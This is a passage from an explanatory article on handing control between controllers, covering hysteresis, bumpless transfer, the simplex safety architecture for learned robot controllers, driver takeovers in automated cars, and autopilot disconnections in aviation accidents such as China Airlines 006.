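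Chattering, or rapid switching back and forth between controllers, wears out motors and makes movements jerky. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in safety filters, which check each proposed action and replace unsafe ones. Near the edge of the safe region, small fluctuations repeatedly switch the filter's constraint on and off.

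*Hysteresis* prevents this by making the threshold for returning control stricter than the threshold for taking it. Suppose the fallback still takes over at 1 metre but keeps control until the robot is within 0.5 metres. If the robot moves towards or away from the path at no more than 0.2 metres per second, every full crossing of the gap takes at least

$$\frac{1-0.5}{0.2}=2.5\text{ seconds}.$$

Hysteresis enforces a minimum time between switches, called a dwell time, without a timer, provided that the system cannot jump across the gap between the two switching thresholds. Hespanha and Morse showed that a certain form of hysteresis makes switching slow enough on average for their stability theorem to apply.

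Hysteresis slows the switching but does not remove its cause. If the robot always drifts outwards from 0.5 metres under the main controller, it will swing between the two thresholds indefinitely.

### Bumpless transfer

A command can also jump at a switch because of what a waiting controller has stored, as with the cruise control described earlier. Any controller with an *integrator*, the part that adds up errors over time, can have this problem. If an integrator with a gain of 0.2 waits for 20 seconds while the error is 0.5, it accumulates

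$$0.2\times0.5\times20=2.0,$$

and the command jumps by that amount when the controller engages. If commands range from −1 to 1, this is enough to drive a motor from one limit to the other.

*Bumpless transfer* is the name for methods that prevent the jump. The simplest is to reset the integrator at the moment of the switch, so that the new controller's first command equals the last command of the old one. Another is to correct the integrator continuously while it waits. If $I$ is the stored value, $e$ the error, $k$ the gain, $u_{\text{applied}}$ the command of the controller in charge and $u_{\text{own}}$ the command the waiting controller would give, then

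$$\frac{dI}{dt}=k\,e+\frac{u_{\text{applied}}-u_{\text{own}}}{T}.$$

The last term pulls the waiting controller's command towards the one in use, and a smaller $T$ makes the pull stronger. If the controller is only the integrator and the applied command is constant, the gap between the two commands settles at $k\,e\,T$. With $T=1$ second, the gap is 0.1 instead of 2.0.

Matching the commands does not make the command right for the situation. If the fallback is braking hard when control returns, a bumpless main controller also starts by braking hard. The method also relies on knowing how the stored value affects the command. This is simple for an integrator, which stores a single number, but a neural network with memory may store hundreds, and there is no comparable formula for setting them. A designer can feed the network observations while it waits, but these will reflect the fallback's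 actions instead of its own, a combination it may never have encountered in training.

### How the simplex architecture works

The *simplex architecture* is a standard way to combine a capable but unproven controller with a trusted one. Lui Sha, Danbing Seto and colleagues developed it in the 1990s. Its original purpose, as Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, recount, was to let engineers test complex new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it was running. It has three parts:

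- The *advanced controller* normally has control. It may be a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it.
- The *fallback controller* is simple enough to analyse. It may perform worse, for example by driving more slowly.
- The *decision module* monitors the system and applies the switching rule.

The switching rule depends on the *recoverable region*, the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. Some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet are outside this region. Suppose a car is 30 metres from a wall and its fallback can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. At 15 metres per second, the car needs 22.5 metres to stop, so the state is recoverable. At 20 metres per second, it needs 40 metres, so the fallback cannot prevent a crash.

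The decision module has to act before the car leaves this region. At 17 metres per second, the car needs 28.9 metres to stop and still has 30. If the advanced controller holds that speed for another tenth of a second, only 28.3 metres will be left, and braking will no longer be enough. Before each action, the decision module therefore predicts the state that would follow. Under the *forward switching condition*, the action goes ahead if that state is recoverable, and otherwise the fallback takes over immediately.

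This rule keeps the system safe whatever the advanced controller does. The system starts in a recoverable state, and each permitted action leads to another recoverable state. When the decision module rejects an action, the current state is still recoverable, so the fallback can take over safely. This depends on a correct estimate of the recoverable region, an accurate prediction of where each action leads, and a check that runs fast enough.

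### How designers find the recoverable region

For most systems nobody can calculate the region exactly, so designers look for a smaller region inside it. If the estimate is too large, the fallback may take over too late, and if it is too small, the fallback takes over needlessly and the advanced controller is of little use.

Nesti and colleagues balanced a pendulum on the end of a motor-driven arm. A neural network was the advanced controller, and the fallback was a simple formula that set the motor's voltage in proportion to the errors in two angles and their speeds. They approximated the region from which the fallback could recover by the largest ellipsoid they could fit around the balanced position. Their instability index is 0 at perfect balance and 1 on the ellipsoid's surface. In simulations that varied the pendulum's physical parameters by 5 percent, the fallback recovered from every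 point they tested on this surface, although they acknowledge that sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. Their decision module also switches to the fallback if the network's output arrives too late.

To save computing time, they left out the one-step prediction and checked only the present state, relying on the ellipsoid being much smaller than the true region. This never caused a failure in their experiments, but the safety argument does not strictly hold without the prediction, because a single bad action could carry the pendulum past the margin.

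In a 2025 study, Jäger and colleagues estimated the region for a delivery robot that must stay within 1 metre of its path. They simulated the fallback from 11,907 starting states on 100 random paths each. Within the region they chose, the fallback never strayed more than 0.681 metres from the path. They then tested the complete system in a more detailed simulator, using a learned controller whose training they had deliberately cut short. On a square track, this controller alone strayed up to 2.753 metres. With the simplex architecture, the largest deviation was 0.936 metres, which met the requirement but exceeded the 0.681 metres found in the earlier simulations. The track had sharp corners, which the random paths had not covered.

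The 2026 study by Jäger and colleagues replaces individual starting points with calculations that cover whole ranges of states at once. It proceeds in two stages:

1. They find an inner ellipsoid around the path in which the fallback makes any two neighbouring trajectories converge, for every path curvature the robot is meant to handle.
2. They divide the remaining states into small cells and calculate bounds on where the fallback could take the robot from each cell within 3.5 seconds. A cell counts as recoverable if every possible trajectory stays within 1 metre of the path and enters the inner ellipsoid. If the calculation fails, they split the cell and try again.

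They repeat the second stage for separate ranges of curvature. While driving, the robot estimates how the path will bend in the next few seconds and uses only the cells that are recoverable for all the curvatures it expects. The resulting region is larger than one that must cover every possible bend, but it depends on the estimate. Averaging over many points of the path can underestimate a sharp bend, while using few points makes the estimate react to noise and causes needless takeovers. The calculation took about 100 minutes for each fallback setting on a laptop. The check during driving took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at most, within a 50-millisecond control period.

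The results show that the guarantee depends heavily on the model behind it. In simulations that used the same equations as the calculation, the researchers reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds in each of 4,000 runs. Predicting one step ahead kept the robot within 1 metre in every run. On the physical robot, where wheels slip and motors respond with a delay, one-step prediction let the robot stray as far as 11.4 metres. Predicting 15 steps ahead, or 0.75 seconds, kept it within 0.7 metres in every setting. However, the designers chose that horizon by trial, and it does not follow from the proof.

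The robot also had two fallbacks, one that recovered from more states and one that drove faster, and the decision module could switch between them during a recovery. In tests on the physical robot with a 10-step prediction, the robot stayed within the 1-metre limit in all 45 takeovers with one fallback alone and all 41 with the other. When the decision module could use both, the robot broke the limit in 3 of 43 takeovers, deviating by at most 1.11 metres. Jäger and colleagues traced these cases to direct switches to the faster fallback during a recovery. The numbers are small, but the results suggest that switching between two certified controllers can reduce their safety margin if the real system differs from the model.

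### When the advanced controller gets control back

A takeover has to happen before the system leaves the recoverable region, but a handback has no such deadline. The system is safe under the fallback, so the designer decides how long to wait. The three designs use different conditions:

| System | The fallback takes over when | The advanced controller returns when |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery robot, 2025 | The robot leaves a slightly reduced estimate of the recoverable region | 12.45 seconds have passed and the state is recoverable |
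| Pendulum, 2025 | The instability index reaches 1 | The index falls below 0.1 |
| Delivery robot, 2026 | The predicted state is recoverable for none of the fallbacks | The robot is well inside the inner ellipsoid |

The fixed wait of 12.45 seconds matches the longest recovery in the simulations. It is easy to implement, but it makes every recovery last as long as the slowest one. On the square track, the poorly trained controller averaged 0.805 metres per second alone and 0.500, the fallback's speed limit, with the simplex architecture. Jäger and colleagues give the long wait as one reason for the lost performance.

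The pendulum's thresholds are an example of hysteresis. The index grows with the square of the deviation, so when it falls to 0.1, the pendulum's deviation is about 32 percent of the distance from balance to the ellipsoid's surface. Nesti and colleagues chose this value by experiment.

In the 2026 design, a factor between 0 and 1 sets how far inside the ellipsoid the robot must be. Values of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 made no systematic difference in simulation, probably because the inner ellipsoid was already far from the edge of the recoverable region. Even with no extra margin, the gap between the two thresholds was large enough to prevent chattering.

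### What the guarantee says about the handback

The simplex architecture guarantees safety because the fallback can always recover, but it does not guarantee that the advanced controller will perform well after it regains control. Suppose the fallback brings a robot back to the centre of its path at low speed, and a learned controller that has never driven slowly steers it outwards again. The decision module will switch to the fallback before the robot breaks the safety limit, and the fallback will bring it back to the same place. This cycle can repeat without end, so the robot may never finish its route.

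Jäger and colleagues make a stronger claim for their 2026 design, that switching cannot cause instability once the robot is inside the inner ellipsoid because a common Lyapunov function exists there. But a common Lyapunov function must decrease under every controller being switched, and their calculation covers only the fallback. They have no such result for the learned controller, and having one would reduce the need for a fallback. Their safety argument still holds because it rests on the forward switching condition, but their claim that no dwell time is necessary does not follow.

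The published procedure also fails to check the advanced controller's first action when control returns to it. The decision module normally checks each of that controller's actions before carrying it out. At the robot's top speed, skipping the check allows 7.5 centimetres of unchecked movement. The margin around the inner ellipsoid would probably absorb this, but the margin might not be enough in a system with a longer control period or a faster response. Running the forward check on the first action as well would fix the problem.

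More basically, these handback conditions test only whether a state is calm, and a calm state can still be unfamiliar, like that of the slow car in the lane example. For the pendulum, calm states are probably familiar too, because a network trained to balance a pendulum spends most of its time near balance. For the delivery robot, they may not be, because its inner ellipsoid depends on heading and distance from the path but not on speed. The decision module therefore cannot distinguish a robot that is unusually slow after a recovery from one at normal speed.

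In a second experiment, Nesti and colleagues used a small wheeled rover whose neural network had trained at speeds of up to 1 metre per second. When they doubled the network's commands to imitate a cyberattack, the rover weaved along a straight corridor and repeatedly came close enough to the walls to trigger speed limits. They think this was probably because the network had not been trained at such high speeds. The safety layer prevented a collision and the rover reached the end of the corridor, but the network did not adapt. The simulated attack, rather than a handback, caused the unfamiliar speed.

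There is little direct evidence about handbacks to learned controllers. In the most realistic test of the 2026 design, the robot followed an urban route three times under a network trained on recordings of human driving. Excluding the start and end of the route, the fallback took over once per run for about a second, and the robot never strayed more than 0.42 metres. After such short takeovers, the robot is unlikely to have been far from the states its network was trained on, so longer recoveries would be a harder test.

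Before returning control, the decision module could simulate the advanced controller from the present state and keep the fallback in control if the simulation soon led to another takeover. This would prevent the endless cycle described above, as long as the simulation was accurate. It would take more computing time than checking the present state, but the fallback could keep the system safe in the meantime.

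### Retraining the controller or blending the commands

The Neural Simplex Architecture, which Phan, Grosu and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a module that retrains the advanced controller, a neural network, after the fallback takes over. The retraining is meant to make the network less likely to propose unrecoverable actions, and the network can later regain control. The decision module and the fallback remain in place, so safety does not depend on the retraining going well.

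Whether retraining helps with handbacks depends on where its data come from. Examples from just before the fallback takes over teach the network to avoid the edge of the recoverable region. But the handback happens at the end of the fallback's turn, and the network needs practice continuing from there. Recordings of the fallback include these states but don't show what would happen if the network resumed control there. The trial handbacks in *VH-GPO* show this for language models, and a simulator could do the same for a robot.

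Because each controller affects the states in which the other takes over, the designer also has to collect new handback states after every round of retraining. A network trained with a fallback in place may also learn to rely on it.

Blending avoids a sudden switch altogether. The system applies a weighted average of the two commands,

$$u=(1-\sigma)\,u_{\text{advanced}}+\sigma\,u_{\text{fallback}},$$

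and the weight $\sigma$ rises from 0 to 1 as the system approaches the edge of the recoverable region. This makes the commands smoother, but an average of two good commands can be a bad one. If one controller steers 20 degrees left around an obstacle and the other 20 degrees right, an equal blend drives straight into it. Jäger and colleagues also warn that the two controllers can cancel each other out and leave the system stuck in a place where neither would have stopped.

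Branicky's pair shows why such a blend is hard to certify. Every mixture of the two controllers with a fixed weight is stable, but *Stability with respect to periodic switching laws does not imply global stability* notes that this is necessary, not sufficient, for stability under arbitrary switching. If the weight depends on the state and changes smoothly but steeply near the axes, the blend behaves almost like the original quadrant rule, and the distance still grows with every turn. A designer therefore has to analyse the two controllers and the changing weight together. The proof may also require bringing in the fallback earlier than necessary, which sacrifices some of the performance that the advanced controller was meant to provide.

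Blending also doesn't keep the learned controller in familiar states. In the earlier example of a car with two controllers, one fast and one slow, an equal blend would drive the car at a medium speed that neither had trained on. The car would avoid the abrupt change at the handover but could spend much longer in unfamiliar states.

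## When a car hands control to its driver

A fallback program can take over within milliseconds because it runs all the time, but a driver who has been reading a message may need several seconds. At motorway speed, the car travels about 30 metres each second. Research on driving has therefore concentrated on how long drivers take to respond and how much warning a car can give them.

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Three levels matter here:

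- At Level 2 (partial automation), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and step in without waiting for a request.
- At Level 3 (conditional automation), the driver may do something else but has to take over when the car requests it.
- At Level 4 (high automation), the car has to reach a safe state by itself if nobody responds.

The *time budget* is the time between a takeover request and the automation reaching its limit, for example at a stationary car or where the lane markings end. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, reports that experiments often allow 7 seconds. At 120 kilometres per hour, a car travels 233 metres in that time, so it has to detect the problem from at least that far away.

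### From the request to steady driving

A driver who hears a request to take over has to look up, reach for the controls, work out what is happening and choose a response. The driver may be holding the wheel before understanding the situation or deciding what to do. *Takeover time* usually runs from the request to the first deliberate input, which many experiments define as turning the wheel by 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal through 10 percent of its travel.

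Liang and colleagues cite findings that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet ready varies little between situations, so most of the difference in takeover time probably comes from looking and deciding. Drivers whose hands are full are an exception. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) cites an experiment in which drivers took longer to move their arms from another task to the wheel than to perceive and interpret the request to take over.

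A driver who brakes at once without checking the next lane has a shorter takeover time than one who looks in the mirrors first. *Takeover quality* covers what happens afterwards, such as how hard the driver brakes, how far the car strays from its lane and how close it comes to a collision. Liang and colleagues found 38 indicators of takeover quality and no agreed standard. Even a seemingly obvious measure, such as distance from an obstacle, can mislead, because a driver can keep that distance large by braking unpleasantly hard.

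### How long drivers take

Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies supplied 520 average takeover times, which ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72. The researchers analysed them in three ways:

1. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, such as driving with and without a handheld device. This gives the best evidence about causes, but each comparison had at most 17 studies behind it.
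2. They correlated conditions with takeover times across all the studies. This uses far more data, but other differences between the experiments can distort the result.
3. They fitted a regression model that estimated the effects of several conditions together and gave each study its own baseline.

The table compares the first and third methods. The model's figures start from a typical experiment in which an urgent situation arises while the driver is doing a visual task that leaves the hands free, and the average takeover time is 2.15 seconds.

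| Condition | Average change within experiments | Change in the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer time budget (in the model, low instead of high urgency) | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task with free hands | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other traffic to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Request includes a sound | −1.41 s | −0.51 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | Not included |
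| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Not included |

The within-experiment figures for traffic, sound and closed eyes each come from five or fewer studies. The two estimates for handheld devices differ partly because the model treats the effect as a percentage of takeover time. It predicts that drivers holding a device take 26 percent longer to take over, which adds little time when an urgent situation already makes them hurry. When urgency is low, the same 26 percent raises the estimate from 3.43 to about 4.3 seconds.

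Takeover time is partly a choice. Drivers with a larger time budget take longer to take over, since they use some of the extra time to assess the traffic or adjust their seat. This may also explain why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, although reactions slow with age. Older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they could wait.

The slowest drivers matter most for safety, but an average takeover time doesn't show how slow they are. Conditions with a longer average also had a wider spread, with a correlation of 0.82. Suppose takeover times average 3.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2, roughly the figures that Liang and colleagues list for an experiment in dense traffic. Suppose also that the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses. About 1 percent of drivers would then need more than 7 seconds. If the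 standard deviation doubled while the average stayed the same, almost 8 percent would.

### What a longer time budget changes

A longer time budget increases takeover time much less than it increases the time left afterwards. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), included in Liang and colleagues' review, drivers had 3, 7, 11 or 15 seconds. They took over in 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds on average, which left about 0.9, 4.0, 7.5 and 11.9 seconds to deal with the problem.

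The remaining time determines how hard the driver has to brake. Suppose a car travels at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle, which it would reach at the end of the time budget $B$. If the driver starts braking after a takeover time $t$, the distance left is $v(B-t)$, and stopping within it takes a deceleration of at least

$$a=\frac{v}{2(B-t)}.$$

In an experiment by Gold and colleagues (2013) at 120 kilometres per hour, drivers took over after 2.10 seconds on average with a 5-second budget and after 2.89 seconds with a 7-second budget. By this formula, stopping would require a deceleration of 5.7 metres per second squared with the 5-second budget and 4.1 with the 7-second budget. The drivers with less time responded 0.8 seconds sooner but would still have had to brake about 40 percent harder.

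A short takeover time is a poor sign of a good takeover. When drivers respond quickly, they tend to brake and steer more harshly, weave more in the lane and crash somewhat more often, largely because they respond fastest when they have the least time. Zhang and colleagues measured only takeover time, not quality, and warn designers against treating a low average time as a goal in itself.

Liang and colleagues propose that outcomes improve as drivers get more time to take over, then gradually decline once that time becomes too long, because drivers may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. They have not yet fitted this curve to data, and the evidence for the decline is thin. In one study they review, older drivers preferred 45 seconds to 15.

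They suggest that the car predict how long the driver will need and add a buffer, instead of using a fixed time budget. Across ten studies, the recommended budgets left an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. This average is weak evidence for how long the buffer should be, because it depends heavily on which budgets the researchers tested. In eight of the eleven studies that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested.

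An experiment comparing buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds provides more direct evidence, as 4 seconds was the shortest that met a preset limit on collisions. If drivers got a 7-second warning, only about 38 percent would have at least 4 seconds left, based on the log-normal distribution above.

### When the steering feels different

A driver who responds in time may still steer badly if the car reacts differently from when the driver last held the wheel. Russell, Harbott and colleagues (2016), in *Motor learning affects Car-To-Driver handover in automated vehicles*, tested this in a real car on a track. They changed the *steering ratio*, the number of degrees that the steering wheel has to turn to move the road wheels by one degree. Russell (2015), in *Driver Adaptation to Changes in Automobile Handling Properties*, gives the reasoning behind the test. In a steady turn,

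$$\frac{r}{\delta}=\frac{U}{N(L+KU^2)},$$

where $r$ is how fast the car rotates, $\delta$ the angle of the steering wheel, $U$ the speed, $N$ the steering ratio and $L$ the length of the car. $K$ describes how much the car resists turning as it goes faster. If $K$ is zero, lowering the ratio from 15:1 to 2:1 makes the car 7.5 times as responsive, just as if its speed had risen from about 14 to 108 kilometres per hour. The researchers could therefore imitate a handover at motorway speed while the car travelled at a safe 8 metres per second.

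Ten drivers aged 23 to 64 each made 20 lane changes, in runs of about 15 seconds. They made 4 with the normal steering ratio, then 10 with the sensitive ratio, then 6 with the normal ratio again. Cruise control held the speed during each run. After each run the car steered itself back to the start, so every run began with the driver taking over the steering.

In the first run with the sensitive ratio, drivers turned the wheel back and forth far more often and more quickly than before, and the car rotated less smoothly. Their steering movement also peaked earlier. By the tenth run, none of these measures differed significantly from its original level.

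When the normal ratio returned, drivers reached the peak significantly later than at the beginning, a sign that they had learned to expect a sensitive car. This after-effect was gone by the last run. In a separate test, drivers did not need a similar period of adjustment when the heaviness of the steering changed.

The drivers knew about each change in advance. In Stanford's account of the research, Kubota (2016) reports that none of the 22 participants in the published study left the course, but even those who could plan for the sensitive steering wobbled at first. Knowing that the car would respond differently was evidently not enough for them to steer it smoothly right away.

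But the change was extreme. Most cars have a positive $K$, which limits how responsive they become at speed. With $L=2.7$ metres and $K=0.0043$, for example, the same rise in speed makes a car only about 3.2 times as responsive. Real drivers can also see that they are going faster, whereas drivers of the test car could not see the new ratio by looking outside.

Seeing the change may not help much, though. In *Drivers Fail To Calibrate To Optic Flow Speed Changes During Automated Driving* (Mole, Markkula and colleagues, 2019), 20 people in a simulator watched the car steer itself around a bend for 10 to 12 seconds and then took over. The researchers changed how fast the car seemed to be going by making the texture of the ground move 50 percent faster or slower than it should have, but kept the car's actual speed at 30 miles per hour.

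When the false speed was present during manual driving, drivers steered about 10 centimetres further towards the inside of the bend with the fast texture than with the slow one. When it was present only while the car steered itself, the estimated difference was small and could have been zero. Mole and colleagues conclude that drivers had probably not adjusted to the apparent speed while they were only watching. Drivers might instead have adjusted and then corrected almost instantly, but in earlier experiments such errors took seconds to develop. Longer automation might give a different result.

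One possible remedy is for the automation to keep partial control of the steering for a few seconds while the driver adjusts. This seems to help when the car starts the handover, but it gets in the way when the driver starts it.

### When automation disengages just before a crash

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, investigated crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, a Level 2 system, hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. In the 16 crashes that NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) analysed, Autopilot gave up control on average less than one second before the first impact. The document does not explain why, but some drivers could have ended Autopilot's control by braking or steering at the last moment.

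After a handover this late, the driver can do almost nothing. Participants in a laboratory test took 0.87 seconds on average to brake, even though they only had to respond to a conspicuous red stop sign. Suppose a driver who reacts that fast is travelling at 30 metres per second, or 108 kilometres per hour, and has one second before reaching an obstacle. Braking at 8 metres per second squared for the remaining 0.13 seconds lowers the speed by about 1 metre per second, so the car still hits the obstacle at about 104 kilometres per hour.

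But the drivers had much longer than a second to act. Where video was available, the scene ahead had been visible for an average of 8 seconds. At 30 metres per second, a driver could have waited 5 of those seconds and still stopped by braking at 5 metres per second squared. In 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between 5 and 2 seconds before impact, although all the cars had registered hands on the wheel. Nine of the 11 cars had given no visual or audible warning to pay attention before the final minute leading up to the crash. Detecting hands on the wheel therefore does not show that the driver is ready to take over.

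A larger analysis, NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), gave similar results. In 135 incidents where the agency could identify the driver's response, 82 percent of the drivers braked less than a second before the crash or not at all. The agency concluded that Autopilot had not done enough to keep drivers attentive, and Tesla recalled the system in December 2023. Both analyses show that a Level 2 system can leave the driver responsible throughout without ensuring that the driver is able to take over. Because they cover only crashes, they don't measure how often drivers step in successfully.

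### When the driver does not respond

Level 3 rules rely on the car as well as the driver. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that keep to their lane by themselves on roads that have no pedestrians or cyclists and have a barrier between opposing traffic. When such a car requests a takeover, it keeps driving and switches off any built-in screen that the driver was using for something else. If the driver does not take over, the car has to perform a *minimum risk manoeuvre*, which normally brings it to a standstill.

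The car may stop in its own lane, in the slowest lane or on the hard shoulder. To drive itself faster than 60 kilometres per hour, it must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre. It may change lanes only if this reduces the risk, and it must normally wait at least 3 seconds after the manoeuvre begins.

The regulation has a separate procedure for sudden danger. If avoiding a collision takes braking of 5 metres per second squared or more, the car must perform an emergency manoeuvre itself. The regulation does not require the car to prevent every collision, but it forbids the system to switch off in situations it may not be able to handle, so a Level 3 car may not abruptly hand control to the driver just before an impact.

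A minimum risk manoeuvre still leaves some risk. A car that has stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle, and the driver who eventually takes over has to get it moving again among fast traffic. This can be harder than the takeover the driver missed, especially for someone who has just woken up.

The original regulation allowed speeds of up to 60 kilometres per hour, which made the technology mainly useful in traffic jams, according to *ALKS* by RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. The current version allows 130 kilometres per hour and lane changes. By May 2026, Britain had a public list of self-driving vehicles for use on its roads, and the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* describes these lane-keeping systems as among the first that drivers could buy. A separate United Nations regulation covers driver assistance, for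 which the driver remains responsible. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in January 2026 a UN working party discussed amending both regulations and nine others to suit fully automated driving.

A driverless taxi may need help from a person elsewhere. In *remote driving*, that person steers and brakes over a network connection. In *remote assistance*, the person answers a question or suggests a route, for example around a blocked lane, while the car still controls its own movements.

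Remote driving has the same problems as a takeover inside the car, and the connection adds a delay. If the picture and the command take half a second in total, a car moving at 10 metres per second will be 5 metres past where the picture showed it when the command arrives. Remote assistance avoids this problem if the car waits at a standstill and checks the helper's suggestion against its own sensors before moving. But the helper can misjudge the scene, because a few camera images may not show what happened before the car stopped.

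### How drivers hand control back

The reviews contain little about control returning to the car. Zhang and colleagues included only studies in which control passed to the driver, and Liang and colleagues studied the same direction. In Russell's experiment, the car took back the steering after every run, but the analysis covers only the periods when drivers were steering.

Even at a calm moment, a driver may hand back a car that is too close to the one in front. At 60 kilometres per hour, Regulation 157 requires a gap of at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres. If the driver has been following at 1 second, the automation starts 10 metres too close. It can restore the gap in 5 seconds by travelling 2 metres per second slower than the car ahead. When another car cuts in, the regulation requires the automation to restore the gap without harsh braking, and the same approach would suit a handback.

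Confusion about who has control can be more dangerous than an awkward starting position. In Autopilot, turning the wheel firmly enough switched off the automatic steering but could leave the cruise control on. NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which drivers appeared to have done this without realising it, leaving the car controlling its own speed with nobody steering. In 43 of them, the car crashed less than 5 seconds after the driver's input.

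The competing systems that NHTSA tested paused their steering assistance when the driver steered and automatically resumed it afterwards. This makes it less likely that nobody is steering and lets drivers make small corrections without losing the assistance. However, it also means that the system decides when to resume steering. NHTSA's comparison includes no measurements of how smoothly the systems resumed.

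### How far simulator results apply to real roads

Only 5 of the 129 studies that Zhang and colleagues pooled used a real car. Volunteers in a simulator know that researchers are watching them, and they usually expect something to happen. Most of the studies also tested the same people in several conditions, and drivers respond about a second faster the second time. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for months is likely to be slower than these volunteers.

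The averages also leave out the worst cases, because a participant who never responds has no takeover time. Short experiments are unlikely to capture the gradual loss of practised skill that worries airlines.

Other differences work in the opposite direction. Participants may feel less need to hurry because a simulated crash hurts nobody. Liang and colleagues calculated that 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers took an average of only 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the experiments. But if these were mostly test drivers whose job was to watch the road, their times are weak evidence about ordinary owners.

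The direction of the main effects is more trustworthy than the exact times. Holding a phone probably slows people down on the road as well as in a simulator, and Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between simple and realistic simulators. But a safe time budget depends on the slowest drivers, whom volunteer experiments are least likely to include. Crash investigations include them but leave out everyone who took over in time. To measure how often takeovers fail, researchers would need records of every takeover request in ordinary cars, including those that drivers answered without difficulty.

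## When an autopilot hands control to the pilots

Airline pilots are better prepared for a takeover than most drivers. They train regularly in simulators, work in pairs, and at cruising altitude are far from anything they could hit. Some takeovers have still ended in disaster, partly because an autopilot can hide a problem until it is severe.

An autopilot keeps an aircraft steady by measuring each deviation and moving the control surfaces to correct it. If a disturbance grows slowly, the correction grows with it, and the flight path looks normal while the autopilot uses up the control movement available to it. Suppose a disturbance of strength $d$ rolls the aircraft to the right, and the autopilot can counter at most $c$. The part that nothing opposes is

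$$\max(0,\;d-c)$$

while the autopilot is on. If a pilot switches it off and the controls return to their central position, the unopposed part becomes $d$. With $c=20$ and a disturbance that grows by 1 every second, the pilots notice nothing for 20 seconds. After 25 seconds they see an imbalance of 5, but a pilot who disconnects the autopilot at that moment has to deal with 25.

Beringer and Harris (1997), in *Automation in General Aviation*, put 29 pilots in a simulated light aircraft and gave each of them four faults. In one, the trim, which holds the nose up or down without pressure on the controls, ran away towards nose-up. The autopilot's pitch motor at first counteracted this, which concealed the fault. Another fault, which banked the aircraft at 6 degrees per second, was much easier to notice. Half the pilots disconnected the autopilot within 8 seconds, but at that rate an aircraft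 can bank by 48 degrees in that time. The slowest pilot took 107 seconds. US certification tests allowed three seconds between noticing such a fault and correcting it, but the experimental times also include the time it took to notice, so the figures are not directly comparable.

The pilots in three well-documented accidents took over in very different conditions:

| Flight | Who or what disconnected the autopilot | Altitude | Bank | Airspeed |
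| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China Airlines 006 (1985) | The captain | 40,400 feet | 64° right | 221 knots |
| American Eagle 4184 (1994) | The autopilot itself | 9,100 feet | About 15° right | About 185 knots |
| Air France 447 (2009) | The autopilot itself | 35,000 feet | Close to level | About 275 knots |

### China Airlines 006

Ten hours into a flight from Taipei to Los Angeles, the outer right engine of a Boeing 747SP lost power. The aircraft could fly safely on three engines, but the stronger thrust on the left now turned and rolled it to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the autopilot could use only the control surfaces on the wings. It could move them only as far as a pilot would by turning the control wheel about 23 degrees.

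The wheel reached that limit 67 seconds before the captain disconnected the autopilot. Until then, the attitude indicator had shown the wings level or banked very slightly to the left, and the heading had barely changed. Apart from the falling airspeed, the turned wheel was the only sign in the cockpit that control was getting worse, and the captain did not regularly check it.

As the aircraft began to roll right, the captain was watching the airspeed and had not noticed the bank. He disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster. The control wheel returned to the centre within about four seconds, then turned as far as 59 degrees to the right, which would have made the roll worse. The aircraft rolled over, pitched almost 70 degrees nose-down and entered cloud. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after he could see the horizon again. All 274 people on board survived, two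 of them with serious injuries.

The captain knew the engine had failed, and he had practised engine failures on 11 simulator flights during his initial 747 training. The procedure in his training manual was to centre the wheel with the rudder trim before disconnecting the autopilot. This is roughly equivalent to bumpless transfer, because it puts the necessary correction in place before the switch. But he had not practised recovering from unusual attitudes (extreme angles of bank or pitch), which was not part of his airline's simulator training or of comparable training at the major US airlines. When the attitude indicators swung round, both pilots thought the instruments had failed.

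The NTSB attributed the accident to the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, with over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. It also concluded that the autopilot had masked the approaching loss of control. The same engine had lost power on two earlier flights without an upset, so the failure alone did not make the aircraft unmanageable. The captain had the knowledge and training to prevent the dive, but little preparation for recovering from it.

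### American Eagle 4184

An ATR 72, a twin-propeller airliner, was circling in icing conditions near Roselawn, Indiana, while it waited to land at Chicago. Rubber boots along the front of its wings could inflate to crack off ice. But unusually large drops of freezing drizzle left a ridge of ice behind the boots, ahead of the ailerons, the hinged surfaces that roll the aircraft.

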